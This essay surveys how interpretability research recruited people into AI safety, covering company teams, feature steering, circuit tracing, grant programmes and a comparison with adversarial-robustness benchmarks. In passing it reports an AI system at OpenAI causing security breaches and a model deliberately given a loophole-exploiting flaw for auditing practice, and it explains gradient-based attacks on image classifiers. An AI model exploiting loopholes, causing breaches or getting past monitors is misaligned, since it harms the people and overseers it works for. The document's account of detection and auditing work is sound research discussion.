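Some established academics now argue for the safety aims in print. Saphra, Wiegreffe and Marius Mosbach co-wrote the paper by Orgad and colleagues, which names alignment as one of five areas where interpretability could be especially useful. They argue that developers can't fully establish whether a model's goals match people's without looking inside it. The other four areas include explaining medical AI to doctors and designing better architectures. Better evidence of recruitment would be the number of academics who studied interpretability before 2021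 and have since published research on deception, hidden goals or the supervision of advanced systems.

Saphra and Wiegreffe expected the difference in motives to matter if alignment researchers ever lost confidence in interpretability. They thought many people in the newer community might then leave and take some of the money with them, while others would continue out of scientific curiosity.

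## Company interpretability teams and their public demonstrations

The interpretability results best known to the public came from AI companies. A company can apply a method to a model that many people already use, show them the result, and offer jobs to those who find it exciting. It is much easier to show that companies tried to recruit this way than to show that it worked.

### Three teams and the people they wanted

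Chris Olah worked on interpretability at Google before leading the interpretability team at OpenAI. Amodei writes that Anthropic's founders made interpretability central to the new company, and its team was working on language models by 2021. The team's page gives no headcount, and McAleese's count of 40 probably includes other safety researchers.

In July 2023 Olah wrote that most of Anthropic's interpretability team had come from fields other than machine learning, including physics, mathematics, biology and neuroscience. Candidates did not need experience in interpretability, but Olah wanted them to have engaged seriously with it, for example by reproducing a published result. Working through free exercises could meet that condition. Three of Anthropic's seven founders also had physics doctorates, so a physicist might have felt at home on any team there.

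The job notice *Team Manager, Interpretability*, online by April 2024, lists physics and neuroscience among the backgrounds of existing staff. It also describes a good candidate as someone who expects advanced AI to transform the world and is passionate about making that go well. A company that selects for this will hire many people who already cared about AI safety, and fewer who would not otherwise have entered the field. Another notice, Anthropic's *Research Scientist, Interpretability*, likens AI research to physics and biology, but that passage describes Anthropic as a whole, so it does little to invite physicists in particular.

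Google DeepMind advertised for a new Applied Interpretability subteam, with a more practical focus than Neel Nanda's team there, that would use models' internals to make the company's products safer. The ideal candidate had experience in machine-learning engineering. A neuroscientist who had never built a large software system would have had a better chance of being hired at Anthropic.

OpenAI continued some interpretability work after Olah left. In 2023 Nick Cammarata, one of Olah's co-authors on *Zoom In*, started a project there that used one language model to explain the neurons of another. Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that about 1.7% of the neurons were interpretable by the project's most generous measure. He now works at Goodfire, an interpretability start-up.

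### Golden Gate Claude

In May 2024 Anthropic published *Scaling Monosemanticity*, which applied sparse autoencoders to Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. Amodei says the work found over 30 million features. Another AI system helped label them because there were too many for a team to read through by hand.

To rebuild a list of activations, a sparse autoencoder adds up the directions of a few features, each multiplied by its strength. In a common version, training minimises

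(error in the rebuilt activations)² + λ × (sum of the feature strengths),

where λ is a number the researchers choose. A larger λ pushes the autoencoder to explain each piece of text with fewer or weaker features, at the price of a worse reconstruction.

Suppose a model has two neurons, and the autoencoder has learned a "bridge" direction (0.6, 0.8) and a "fog" direction (1, 0). On a sentence about a bridge in fog, the activations are (2.2, 1.6). The autoencoder can rebuild them exactly as 2 × bridge + 1 × fog, although neither neuron stands for bridges.

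Anthropic made Golden Gate Claude, the model that kept bringing up the bridge, by amplifying one of these features. In the invented example, a weather forecast that mentions only fog has the activations (1, 0). Adding the bridge direction at strength 10 gives (7, 8), which points almost exactly towards "bridge", so the rest of the model processes the forecast as if it were overwhelmingly about bridges. The cheerfulness experiment for beginners uses the same operation, but its direction comes from handwritten happy and sad prompts instead of an autoencoder.

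The demonstration was good evidence that the feature affected what the model did, and was not merely active when bridges came up. But a bridge is an easy case, because anyone can see whether a model is talking about one. It is much harder to check that a feature labelled "deception" responds to every kind of deception, and researchers cannot monitor features they have not found. Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, of which 30 million features would cover at most 3%.

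### Tracing and the Jacobian lens

In 2025 Anthropic's researchers moved from studying single features to tracing how features activate one another. Amodei gives the example of a model asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, and the Texas feature together with one for "capital" then activates one for Austin.

Researchers trace such a path by estimating how much each active feature contributes to later ones. If the Dallas feature has strength 2 and its connection to the Texas feature has weight 1.5, it contributes 3 to Texas (these numbers are also invented). They can then test the path with a version of activation patching. Replacing Texas with California in the model's internal activity should change the answer to Sacramento, unless the model had memorised the pair "Dallas, Austin".

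The team also traced how a model plans ahead for a rhyme and how it shares concepts between languages. Such results are easy to explain to people without a mathematical background, and they bear on whether a model's stated reasoning matches what it does. But the team had found only a few circuits, largely by hand, and Amodei expects that there are millions.

The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic introduced in 2026, reads out the concepts a model represents partway through its layers. A Jacobian is a table of how much each number later in the network changes when a number earlier in it changes slightly. The researchers averaged these tables over many positions in text and used the average to translate a middle layer's activations into words.

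If raising one activation by 0.1 typically raises the model's score for the word "Texas" by 0.2, the slope is 2. If that activation is 3 while the model reads the question about Dallas, it adds 6 to the lens's score for "Texas". The word can therefore appear in the lens's readings even though the model only writes "Austin". Anthropic used such readings to argue that Claude has a kind of mental workspace, holding thoughts that do not appear in its output.

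The lens is an approximation because it uses one average slope, although the true slope varies from text to text. Still, it lets newcomers read a model's intermediate steps as words without first interpreting millions of features.

### Did the demonstrations bring people in?

Anthropic used its research to advertise jobs. Olah and four colleagues included a section called "Open Roles in Mechanistic Interpretability" in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), between notes on unfinished experiments. They called the field small but fast-growing. In a job notice, Anthropic refers applicants to *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the tracing papers and an appearance on Hard Fork, a New York Times podcast.

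Dario Amodei's April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* was partly a recruitment notice. He described a race between understanding models and making them more powerful, and bet that interpretability would become a reliable "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. Anthropic's target was to detect most problems in models by 2027. Amodei told readers that it was an ideal time to join the field, and mentioned Anthropic's open positions. He also warned competitors that Anthropic would try to turn interpretability into a commercial advantage, and urged them to invest more in it if they did not want that to happen.

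The essay also gave an example more relevant to safety than the Golden Gate Bridge one. One team deliberately gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task, and other teams had to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. The example left open whether such tools beat simpler methods, but it gave readers some idea of what the job might involve.

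The available evidence includes no applicants who credit a demonstration with changing their plans. One person who paused a doctorate to join Anthropic's team in 2023 praised the colleagues and the importance of the problems, but they joined before Golden Gate Claude was released. Most researchers whose careers are documented also entered the field before then. Nanda was won over by Olah's research on image models, which suggests that a striking result can attract people, but he had already decided to work on alignment. Two others were shaken by ChatGPT, which demonstrated what models could do rather than how they worked.

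Follow-up research is better documented. After Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* applied sparse autoencoders to a small language model in 2023, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 on the method. The Jacobian lens attracted follow-up work within months. A post on the forum LessWrong introduced a variant, the R-lens, which calculates the slopes differently. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) then announced the J++ lens in *Circuits Updates*, which deals with positions in a text that give misleading slopes.

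If the slopes at four positions are 2.0, 2.2, 1.8 and 14, the average is 5, although three of the four are close to 2. The J++ lens groups similar activations, calculates a Jacobian for each group and learns how much weight to give each one, which in practice mostly means discarding the bad groups. Ayonrinde led the project as a fellow in Anthropic's programme and released the code and a public demonstration on Neuronpedia.

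This shows that a company's release can quickly change what researchers work on. It is much weaker evidence of recruitment, because a burst of papers indicates recruitment only if some of the authors are new to the field. Nanda's team was already in the field, and Ayonrinde had already joined a fellowship.

Timing is even weaker evidence that public demonstrations drew people into the field. Submissions to the main workshop grew more than fivefold between 2024 and 2026, a period that included the tracing results, Amodei's essay and the naming of mechanistic interpretability on MIT Technology Review's 2026 list of breakthrough technologies. But applications to ARENA and MATS, which also teach other kinds of safety research, were rising steeply too. The magazine's list may also have followed the field's growth rather than caused it.

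Fellowships could test fairly easily whether company releases draw people to interpretability by asking applicants what first interested them and when. If interest in interpretability jumped after a release while interest in evaluations did not, the release would be a likely cause. Even then, some of the new applicants might only have switched from another kind of safety work.

### Goodfire and its agreement with OpenAI

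Goodfire is the clearest commercial success. It announced a $50 million funding round in April 2025, less than a year after its founding, with Anthropic among the investors, according to the company. Investors must have agreed to the round before they could have read the essay Amodei published that month, so the essay did not prompt the funding.

Ten months later Goodfire raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion (SiliconANGLE, *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform*, 2026). Its staff include founding members of the interpretability efforts at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and professors on leave, though its page doesn't name them. These people were already in the field, so their move to Goodfire isn't evidence of recruitment into it. Goodfire's chief executive, Eric Ho, said in *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, a podcast from the venture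 capital firm Sequoia Capital, that many people in mechanistic interpretability come from computational neuroscience or cognitive science. That fits the career histories, though Ho gave no figures and has a company to promote.

Goodfire also trains early-career researchers and engineers. Its *Research Fellow, AI Interpretability* offered them a mentored project of one or two months, with computing costs paid and a possible path to a permanent job. It is unclear how many of these fellows Goodfire has hired, or how many of its staff came from outside fellowships such as MATS.

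A job at Goodfire need not be in alignment. For a separate engineering fellowship, the company sought people to build systems for users and listed product impact among its priorities. Its customers included the Mayo Clinic, a hospital group, and Rakuten, a Japanese technology company. A physicist who joins to study medical models may do valuable work without contributing to AI safety.

The agreement with OpenAI brings Goodfire much closer to alignment. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's staff struggled to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. Sam Altman and other leaders spoke with Goodfire several times, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that Altman was especially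 interested in the work of Cammarata, a former OpenAI employee. Goodfire turned down the purchase, reportedly because it expected to be more valuable on its own.

On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Goodfire would be one of four outside organisations to work inside the company. Goodfire's researchers will examine models' internals to monitor training runs, find faults and check alignment. Their work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns.

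Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes Goodfire's help but thinks it looks a lot like contract work. Comparison with Apollo Research, another of the four, supports the view that Goodfire is closer to a hired specialist than an independent inspector. Apollo will publish two reports and can explain how any redactions OpenAI requests affect its conclusions. This difference hardly matters for recruitment, because OpenAI had a real safety problem, looked for people who could read a model's internals, and nearly bought a firm of them.

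### Prestige and the concentration on one method

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks prestige harmed the field. When Nanda's team announced a change of strategy, Hendrycks commented that the safety community should reflect on its "genius worship culture", and gave Olah as the example. In his view, one approach had dominated for years and its disappointing results were foreseeable. His doubts predated the announcement, since he had left interpretability out of his own list of open safety problems years earlier.

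Some of the evidence supports him. Nanda's team later concluded that, in the first six months after *Towards Monosemanticity*, it had learned little about whether sparse autoencoders worked, because it had not measured progress on useful tasks. Beginners took up the method too. Anthropic's way of working may also encourage researchers to concentrate on a few topics. The company tells applicants that it prefers a few large research efforts to smaller puzzles, which is sensible within one organisation but risky if everyone outside copies those efforts.

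Deference is only one possible explanation. Nanda's team thought autoencoders might give an interpretable account of any activation, which would have made most other interpretability work easier. That was a good reason to try them regardless of who had proposed them, and several teams could have tried them for the same reason.

Cammarata's recent essay strengthens the worry about deference. The car detector in *Zoom In*, whose signal seemed to spread into neurons for dogs, helped convince much of the field that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. Cammarata found that circuit with Olah in 2019 and now believes they misread it, because nothing later in the network recovers the car signal from the dog neurons. He has seen no other such circuit and knows of no other published example.

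He also offers new evidence. With an improved architecture but the same size and training data, the image model's last layer became almost entirely interpretable, whereas hardly any of its neurons had been before. In a preliminary check of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, he estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative sides separately. If he is right, the networks were never very tangled, and many newcomers spent years on tools for untangling them.

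He may well be wrong. Chris Potts, a Stanford professor, objects that the essay is little more than a hunch, according to MIT Technology Review's coverage, as summarised in *Media Monitor* (2026). Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Even a neuron with one recognisable function can take part in computations nobody can follow.

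The money and senior staff are real benefits, and they probably outlast any one method, since someone hired to train autoencoders can learn to use a Jacobian lens in a few weeks. Prestige seems to have harmed the choice of problems more than the supply of people. It also affects whose criticism gets heard when the field goes wrong. Cammarata's essay drew enormous attention, including from OpenAI's chief executive, but he had helped to found the approach he was criticising. An outsider who wrote the same 26,000-word essay would probably have waited much longer for readers.

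## Grants and funding calls for interpretability researchers

Studying interpretability outside an AI company requires money for salaries and computers. In October 2021 Open Philanthropy, an American funder now called Coefficient Giving, invited proposals on four alignment topics, including interpretability. It ran a larger call on technical AI safety in 2025.

In 2024 the US National Science Foundation paid Northeastern University to build the National Deep Inference Fabric, a shared computing service for studying the internals of large models. The UK AI Security Institute launched The Alignment Project in July 2025 with governments, charities and companies, including Anthropic. Schmidt Sciences, a research charity founded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, opened a pilot programme for interpretability in spring 2026, alongside a broader programme on trustworthy AI.

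| Programme | Date | Money | Who could apply | Did applicants have to address catastrophic risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, alignment | October 2021 | Up to $1 million each | Anyone | Yes, with an explanation |
| NSF, Deep Inference Fabric | 2024 | $9 million to one university | US researchers can use the service | No |
| Open Philanthropy, technical safety | Early 2025 | About $40 million planned, usually $50,000 to $5 million each | Experts and newcomers, including graduate students | Only if asked |
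| The Alignment Project | July 2025 | £27 million in the end, usually £50,000 to £1 million each | Universities, non-profits and companies | Yes, security risks from misaligned AI |
| Schmidt Sciences, trustworthy AI | Closed May 2026 | Up to $5 million or more each | Universities, national laboratories and non-profits worldwide | Yes, with a plausible argument about frontier AI |
| Schmidt Sciences, interpretability | Closed May 2026 | $300,000 to $1 million each | The same | No, but the work had to concern deception |

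### From understanding networks to beating simpler methods

In 2021 Open Philanthropy required applicants to explain how success would help prevent specific alignment failures, or otherwise make it less likely that power-seeking AI takes most of humanity's influence over the future. It wanted most of each proposal to cover the research itself, but said it would examine this explanation critically.

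The call was much less strict about whether the results would be useful. Chris Olah wrote its interpretability part and proposed fully understanding a neural network as the long-term goal. One way to prove this understanding would be to rebuild the network with handwritten weights, without looking at the original. In the meantime, he welcomed any work that made general progress, and preferred a rigorous account of a small part of a model to a loose account of the whole. He recommended that beginners look for new features and circuits because they could reliably find something interesting.

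Olah knew this was far from a safety tool. The largest circuit anyone had reverse-engineered had about 50,000 parameters, and language models already had billions. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, still said he was very excited about the approach, especially work on small parts of models done without much concern for scale.

In its *Request for Proposals* (2025), Open Philanthropy asked for more practical results from interpretability, noting that the field had produced few real-world applications and had seldom beaten methods that use only a model's inputs and outputs. Seven of the 21 research areas came under "model transparency", but only one of those seven was among the funder's eight favourites. That area applies white-box techniques, which look inside a model, to realistic tasks such as steering it or finding inputs that make it misbehave.

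In its detailed guide to the same call, Coefficient Giving required these projects to compare their methods with the strongest available baselines, meaning simpler methods for the same task. It gave the example of researchers who used sparse autoencoder features to reduce a model's bias but did no better than with a well-written prompt.

A method that performs worse than a baseline can still be useful alongside it. Suppose a probe catches 80% of a model's lies, and a second model that reads the answers catches 85%. If they miss lies independently, together they miss only 0.2 × 0.15 = 3%, although their false alarms also add up. According to the guide, a weaker probe could be useful if the combination beat the baseline alone.

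Basic science was still eligible, and Coefficient Giving wanted researchers to study small artificial networks and look for alternatives to sparse autoencoders. One suggested project was to build on Adam Shai and Paul Riechers's research by working out how small models update their estimates of what is producing a sequence. Riechers had once thought he had nothing to contribute to AI safety.

In its 2026 pilot, Schmidt Sciences sought methods that detect or reduce deception in language models and that outperform baselines with no access to the weights. It excluded sparse autoencoder research that didn't test whether the autoencoders help with monitoring or steering. It welcomed negative results showing where ordinary fine-tuning consistently works better.

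Funders changed at different speeds. The Alignment Project's 2025 research agenda acknowledged the faults of sparse autoencoders but still invited work on training them more efficiently. It also called for better lie detectors and ways to change a model's internal beliefs during a test.

In 2021 an academic had to make a convincing case about catastrophe but could study almost any tractable circuit. Under Schmidt's pilot, an academic who found AI catastrophe far-fetched could apply honestly, but had to show that a method worked on deception. These terms probably attract a wider range of people and leave them less room to spend the money on tidy puzzles. They also make a grant from the pilot weak evidence of what the recipient believes about AI risk.

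### Salaries for people between jobs

Small grants to individuals are the most direct way for funders to recruit researchers. Someone who leaves a job or a postdoc to learn a new field may need only six months' income, which large research calls are badly suited to provide.

The Long-Term Future Fund was the best-known source of such grants. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues report in *April 2023* that the fund paid out $12.16 million in 327 grants between January 2022 and April 2023, an average of about $37,000. It accepted 37% of all applications, and half of those it didn't reject immediately. The grants went to many kinds of work, not only interpretability, but applicants without a university post or a long publication record evidently had a fair chance.

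Nathaniel Monson received an April 2023 grant of $70,000 to spend six months studying for a transition to alignment research, with a focus on mechanistic interpretability, according to a copy of the fund's database at Longterm Wiki. Monson planned to work on neurons that respond to several unrelated things. The entry records only the plan, so it does not show whether the move lasted.

The fund also paid for tools that other newcomers rely on. Longterm Wiki's *Year-long stipend to work as the primary maintainer of TransformerLens* (2026) records a $90,000 grant to Bryce Meyer. Because so many beginners use TransformerLens, this grant may have helped more people than several individual stipends.

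In 2026 EA Funds announced that it was closing its Long-Term Future Fund, which had made more than 820 grants totalling just under $35 million. In EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, an outgoing manager explains that few other funders supported AI safety when the fund began in 2017. Several funders now run large programmes, including some for people changing careers. EA Funds has started a successor, the Transformative AI Fund.

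Government money is harder to use between jobs. Applicants to the UK's Alignment Project had to name a university, non-profit or company, and the project normally paid monthly in arrears. A physicist who has just resigned can't manage on those terms, as a professor can, because no university is paying the salaries in the meantime.

### Students, computers and professors

A professor can use one grant to recruit several people. If a doctoral student costs $100,000 a year (a round figure for illustration), $1 million pays for five students for two years, and they will probably work on whatever the grant is for. But Neel Nanda estimates that a doctorate takes four to six years, and Open Philanthropy's 2021 grants normally lasted no more than two years and were not renewable. Open Philanthropy could invite outstanding grantees to apply for more, but a supervisor couldn't count on that when admitting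 a student.

In 2025 the funder also offered start-up money to new professors and to people still looking for a faculty job. These grants could have a longer-lasting effect, because a professor's first students and equipment tend to determine what the laboratory does for years. Graduate students could apply directly, for example to pay for more computing power.

Free computing can recruit people without paying them. According to HigherGov's *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models*, the American project (NDIF) has three parts: computers that host the largest open models, software for inspecting and changing the models' computations, and training developed with a consortium of 63 universities and colleges. NDIF now offers researchers free remote access to models that few laboratories could run themselves.

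The project was due to run from May 2024 to April 2028, and NSF had committed $6.2 million of the $9 million by August 2025. NSF justified the project by the need to understand AI's capabilities, limitations, safety and effects on society. Users don't need to be interested in AI catastrophe, and linguists or medical researchers may use the service for their own questions. The project probably brings many more people to interpretability than to alignment research.

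Professors also have to hear about a call before it can change their plans, and universities help by passing calls on. In *Open call* (2026), UC Santa Cruz notified its science faculty and researchers, some of whom would never read an alignment forum, of Schmidt's interpretability pilot.

The Alignment Project made a special effort to reach outsiders, including people who "may have never considered this topic before". UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* sorts the project's questions by academic discipline so that applicants can find their own. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, at most 7.5% of the applications.

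The Alignment Project's winners show that funding can bring academics into alignment without interpretability. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, both economists, will study how rules and incentives could help control AI systems. If more funders write questions in terms that economists and mathematicians already use, fewer academics will need interpretability as a way into alignment. However, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, so the project may not continue.

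### One grantee who changed topic and one project already under way

Logan Smith's research changed direction while the Long-Term Future Fund was paying for it. The fund gave Smith a stipend of $40,000 every six months for two years, or $160,000 in all, to build language-model tools that would help alignment researchers by giving feedback and generating text. Smith and several collaborators then published work that used sparse autoencoders to find interpretable directions in language models, as described in the fund's *May 2023 to March 2024*.

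The fund also supported Hoagy Cunningham, the first author, for the same work. Anthropic later published similar research, which attracted far more attention. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund believes Anthropic then hired some of the independent researchers whose work on sparse autoencoders the fund had supported. If so, small grants helped start a line of research usually credited to a company, and helped some of the researchers get permanent jobs.

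Smith was already working on alignment, though, so this was only a change of topic within the field. The money was also given for a different stated purpose, so it didn't push Smith towards interpretability. It let Smith follow a promising idea, which a grant with strict deliverables might have prevented.

By contrast, the Alignment Project is funding Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford to test an optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights during training. Silverstein had already developed this optimiser with G. Bruno De Luca. Its behaviour follows a known probability distribution, which could make it easier to predict what kind of model training will produce. The grant pays for larger tests and for new research into whether the method can steer training towards aligned solutions.

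That is a good use of safety money, but the method existed before the grant. The project isn't interpretability research, although Ganguli had received money under the interpretability heading of Open Philanthropy's 2021 call. He appears on both lists, about four years apart, which is modest evidence that academics who take safety grants can stay interested in safety.

Professors are good at describing their existing work in a funder's terms, so a list of grantees can't show how many changed direction. Comparing their publications before and after the award would help. As with fellowships, applicants who narrowly missed out would make a useful comparison group, and The Alignment Project has 41 shortlisted applicants it didn't fund.

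### Interpretability's share of the money

Funders' public records allow only a rough estimate, and the best place to start is Open Philanthropy's 2021 call. Open Philanthropy names 23 recipients and sorts them by topic. Five are under interpretability: David Bau, Eugene Belilovsky, Ruth Fong, Ganguli and Roger Grosse. The funder gives a total of $15.7 million but no individual amounts. If everyone received the same,

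5 ÷ 23 × $15.7 million = $3.4 million,

or about 22% of the money. If the list is complete and nobody received more than the usual limit of $1 million, interpretability's share was at most $5 million, or 32%. The list may leave some recipients out, and the total has also changed. An earlier version of the page, Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems*, put it at $14.5 million.

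The 22% share is close to McAleese's estimate that 20% of technical safety staff work on interpretability. But it describes one funder's choices in a single round, and the share for the whole field depends heavily on what counts as safety funding. Adding the Deep Inference Fabric's $9 million to both the interpretability funding and the total gives $12.4 million out of $24.7 million, or 50%. Including it would be misleading, because NSF didn't present the project mainly as safety research and most of its users may never work on safety.

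The Long-Term Future Fund's database can't settle the matter either. Longterm Wiki's copy contains 544 grants, about two thirds of the total the fund reports. In the 2022–23 report, 52 of the 327 grants have no public write-up because the recipients asked for privacy. Even the published descriptions can mislead, since sorting the grants by stated purpose would have put Smith's under language-model tools.

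The newer programmes are larger, but they don't report interpretability funding separately. Schmidt Sciences' *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025) announced 27 projects on the safety of AI systems in general. The Alignment Project's 60 awards cover many disciplines. A reader could sort the projects by their descriptions, but would also need the size of each grant to calculate interpretability's share of the funding accurately.

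## Comparison with adversarial robustness research

Research on adversarial robustness brought academics close to AI safety before interpretability did. From about 2014 to 2020, machine-learning researchers wrote thousands of papers on adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered to make a model go wrong. Many found the problem interesting in itself, and people who worried about advanced AI wanted it solved. These researchers have had longer to move into alignment than most people who came through interpretability, so what they did next is a useful precedent.

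The connection to safety was in print by 2016, when *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al.) listed five problems that researchers could already experiment on. One was robustness to distributional shift, which means behaving sensibly in conditions unlike those of training. The paper's example was a cleaning robot that learns its habits in an office and then does something dangerous in a factory. An adversarial example is a harsher test of the same kind, because an opponent chooses the unfamiliar input.

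"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) argued that researchers could study accidents without invoking superintelligence, and that invoking it could lead to needless speculation. Two of its co-authors, Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, were then at Google Brain, five years before Anthropic was founded. The paper's approach let academics work on safety without having an opinion about catastrophic risk, and interpretability later offered outsiders the same freedom.

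### How small changes fool an image classifier

The standard test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of colour photographs in ten classes, such as horses, ships and frogs. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels, with a red, a green and a blue value for every pixel, for a total of 3,072 values. Each value is a whole number from 0 to 255, and the attacker may change it by at most 8, so a value of 100 can become anything from 92 to 108. Researchers usually divide the values by 255 and write the limit as ε = 8/255, or about 0.031.

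People seldom notice changes this small, but thousands of them can add up if they all shift a classifier's output in the same direction. Suppose a very simple classifier multiplies each of the 3,072 values by a weight of either +0.02 or −0.02, adds the results, and answers "horse" if the total is positive. An attacker lowers every value with a positive weight by 0.031 and raises every value with a negative weight by the same amount. The total falls by 3,072 × 0.02 × 0.031, or about 1.9. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically shift the total by only about 0.03. A photograph with a total of 1.5 would therefore still be classified as a horse after random changes, but not after the attack.

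A real network is more complicated, so the attacker calculates its gradient, which shows how a small change to each value would affect the network's error. In the usual attack, projected gradient descent, the attacker moves every value a little in the direction that increases the error, recalculates the gradient and repeats. With steps of 2, a value of 100 might go to 102, 104, 106 and 108, then stay there because of the limit.

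The best-known defence, adversarial training, makes the network practise on such attacks. Its aim is to find the weights θ that achieve

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ of L(f(x + δ), y) ], where ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Here x is a photograph, y is its correct label, f is the network and L is its error. The attacker changes the photograph by δ, and ‖δ‖ is the largest change to any single value. The inner maximum is the largest error the attacker can cause, and the outer minimum is the training to reduce that error. Aleksander Madry's group at MIT established this version of the defence in a 2018 conference paper.

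### Keeping score

Robust accuracy is the share of test photographs that a classifier gets right no matter which permitted change an attacker makes. Researchers can't try every permitted change, so they run an attack and count the photographs on which it fails. A weak attack therefore makes a classifier look more robust than it is.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tried to solve this with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that need no tuning. Two are versions of projected gradient descent that adjust their own step size and differ in how they measure error. The third searches for the smallest change that alters the classifier's answer, and the fourth uses no gradients. Each attack runs only on the photographs the classifier still gets right after the earlier attacks. If a classifier gets 94 of 100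 photographs right and the attacks then fool it on 15, 4, 0 and 1 of them, its robust accuracy is 74%.

One of Croce and Hein's experiments shows how a defence can look strong by accident. Suppose a network gives "horse" a score of 2 and "deer" a score of 1, which it converts into a 73% probability of a horse. Because the probability is below 1, there is a gradient for the attacker to follow. If someone multiplies both scores by 1,000, every decision stays the same, but the computer rounds the probability to exactly 1 and the gradient to 0. The attack now fails, although the network is as easy to fool as before. They found a published model with nearly this problem, and dividing its scores by a constant gave a much more accurate measure of its robustness.

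In tests on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers, AutoAttack produced lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported in all but two cases. For 13 classifiers, the accuracy was lower by more than 10%.

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, then built a public ranking on AutoAttack. They rerun the test on each model themselves, and also list the result of any stronger attack that somebody finds. These are some of the CIFAR-10 scores that RobustBench listed in April 2026:

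| Model | Accuracy on unaltered photographs | Best known robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, no defence | 94.8% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training by Madry's group, 2018 | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| Best of 2020 | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| Best of 2023 | 93.3% | 71.1% |
| Best of 2024, still first | 93.7% | 73.7% |

About three quarters of the improvement since 2018 came by the end of 2020. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still listed the 2024 model as the leader. The top RobustBench score on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes, is only about 43%.

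### What a score did for newcomers

A doctoral student could change one thing in a ranked model and test whether its score rose. The test takes two lines of code, and Croce and colleagues released more than 80 trained models for anyone to build on. The student could immediately compare the result with everyone else's, and a higher score was a recognised reason to publish. Most of the ranked models came from papers at leading conferences.

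Newcomers could also publish by breaking somebody else's defence. This suited people with a background in computer security, and it was often quicker than building a defence, because one successful attack is enough to show that a defence fails.

Beginners in adversarial robustness did not need much skill at choosing research questions, because the field had already agreed on the question. A beginner in interpretability can run an experiment just as quickly, but usually depends on more experienced people to judge whether the finding matters, so a student far from the main research groups would probably have found robustness easier to enter.

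MeanSparse, the defence ranked second in April 2026, shows how approachable such a project is and how easily it can mislead. Its developers took the top-ranked model, which another team had trained, and added a step that removes small variations in its internal activity. The AutoAttack score rose from 73.7% to 75.3%. An attack adapted to this defence then reduced the score to 73.1%, slightly below the best known score of the model without the extra step. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) still calls MeanSparse the most robust model because its comparison uses the AutoAttack figure.

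### Defences that failed and rules that fitted no attacker

The worst failures came before there was a standard test. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences that ICLR had just accepted. Seven of them worked by making the gradient useless to the attacker, intentionally or not. Athalye and his co-authors broke six of the seven completely and the other partly.

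For example, a defence might round every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 16. The values 100 and 101 both become 96, so a small change like this has no effect on the output, and the gradient is zero. The attacker can still run the network with the rounding in place but calculate the gradient as if it were not there. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong but accurate enough to guide the attack. Attacks of this kind reduced several of the defences to 0% accuracy, while the adversarial training defence from Madry's group kept 47%.

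All nine papers had passed peer review with impressive scores. The scores made the papers easy to compare and publish, but a high score could still come from a weak test.

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, objected to testing models against changes nobody could notice. They looked for a real product that an attacker would have to fool this way, and found no convincing case. Papers often mentioned an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign so that a self-driving car misreads it. But the attacker could knock the sign over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and always works. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match can crop or re-film the picture to get past an automatic filter, because viewers will put up with the visible changes.

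Such changes go far beyond ε, and so does moving a whole picture one pixel sideways, which people hardly notice. Even so, Gilmer and colleagues counted well over fifty papers that used essentially the same rules. Ian Goodfellow, one of those colleagues, had written some of the earliest papers on adversarial examples, so the criticism came from inside the field.

The usual defence of the rules is that resisting tiny changes is necessary for security, though not sufficient. A classifier that fails when each input value changes by 3% is unlikely to withstand an attacker with more freedom. This is a reasonable argument for starting with tiny changes, but a weaker argument for still focusing on them ten years later.

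The score also drew attention away from what it didn't measure. Bunzel compared the 98 defended CIFAR-10 models on the leaderboard with ordinary ones. On unaltered photographs, the defended models were on average 12 percentage points less accurate than the best ordinary model, and 7.6 points less accurate than ordinary models of the same or a similar design. Papers on robustness rarely reported this gap.

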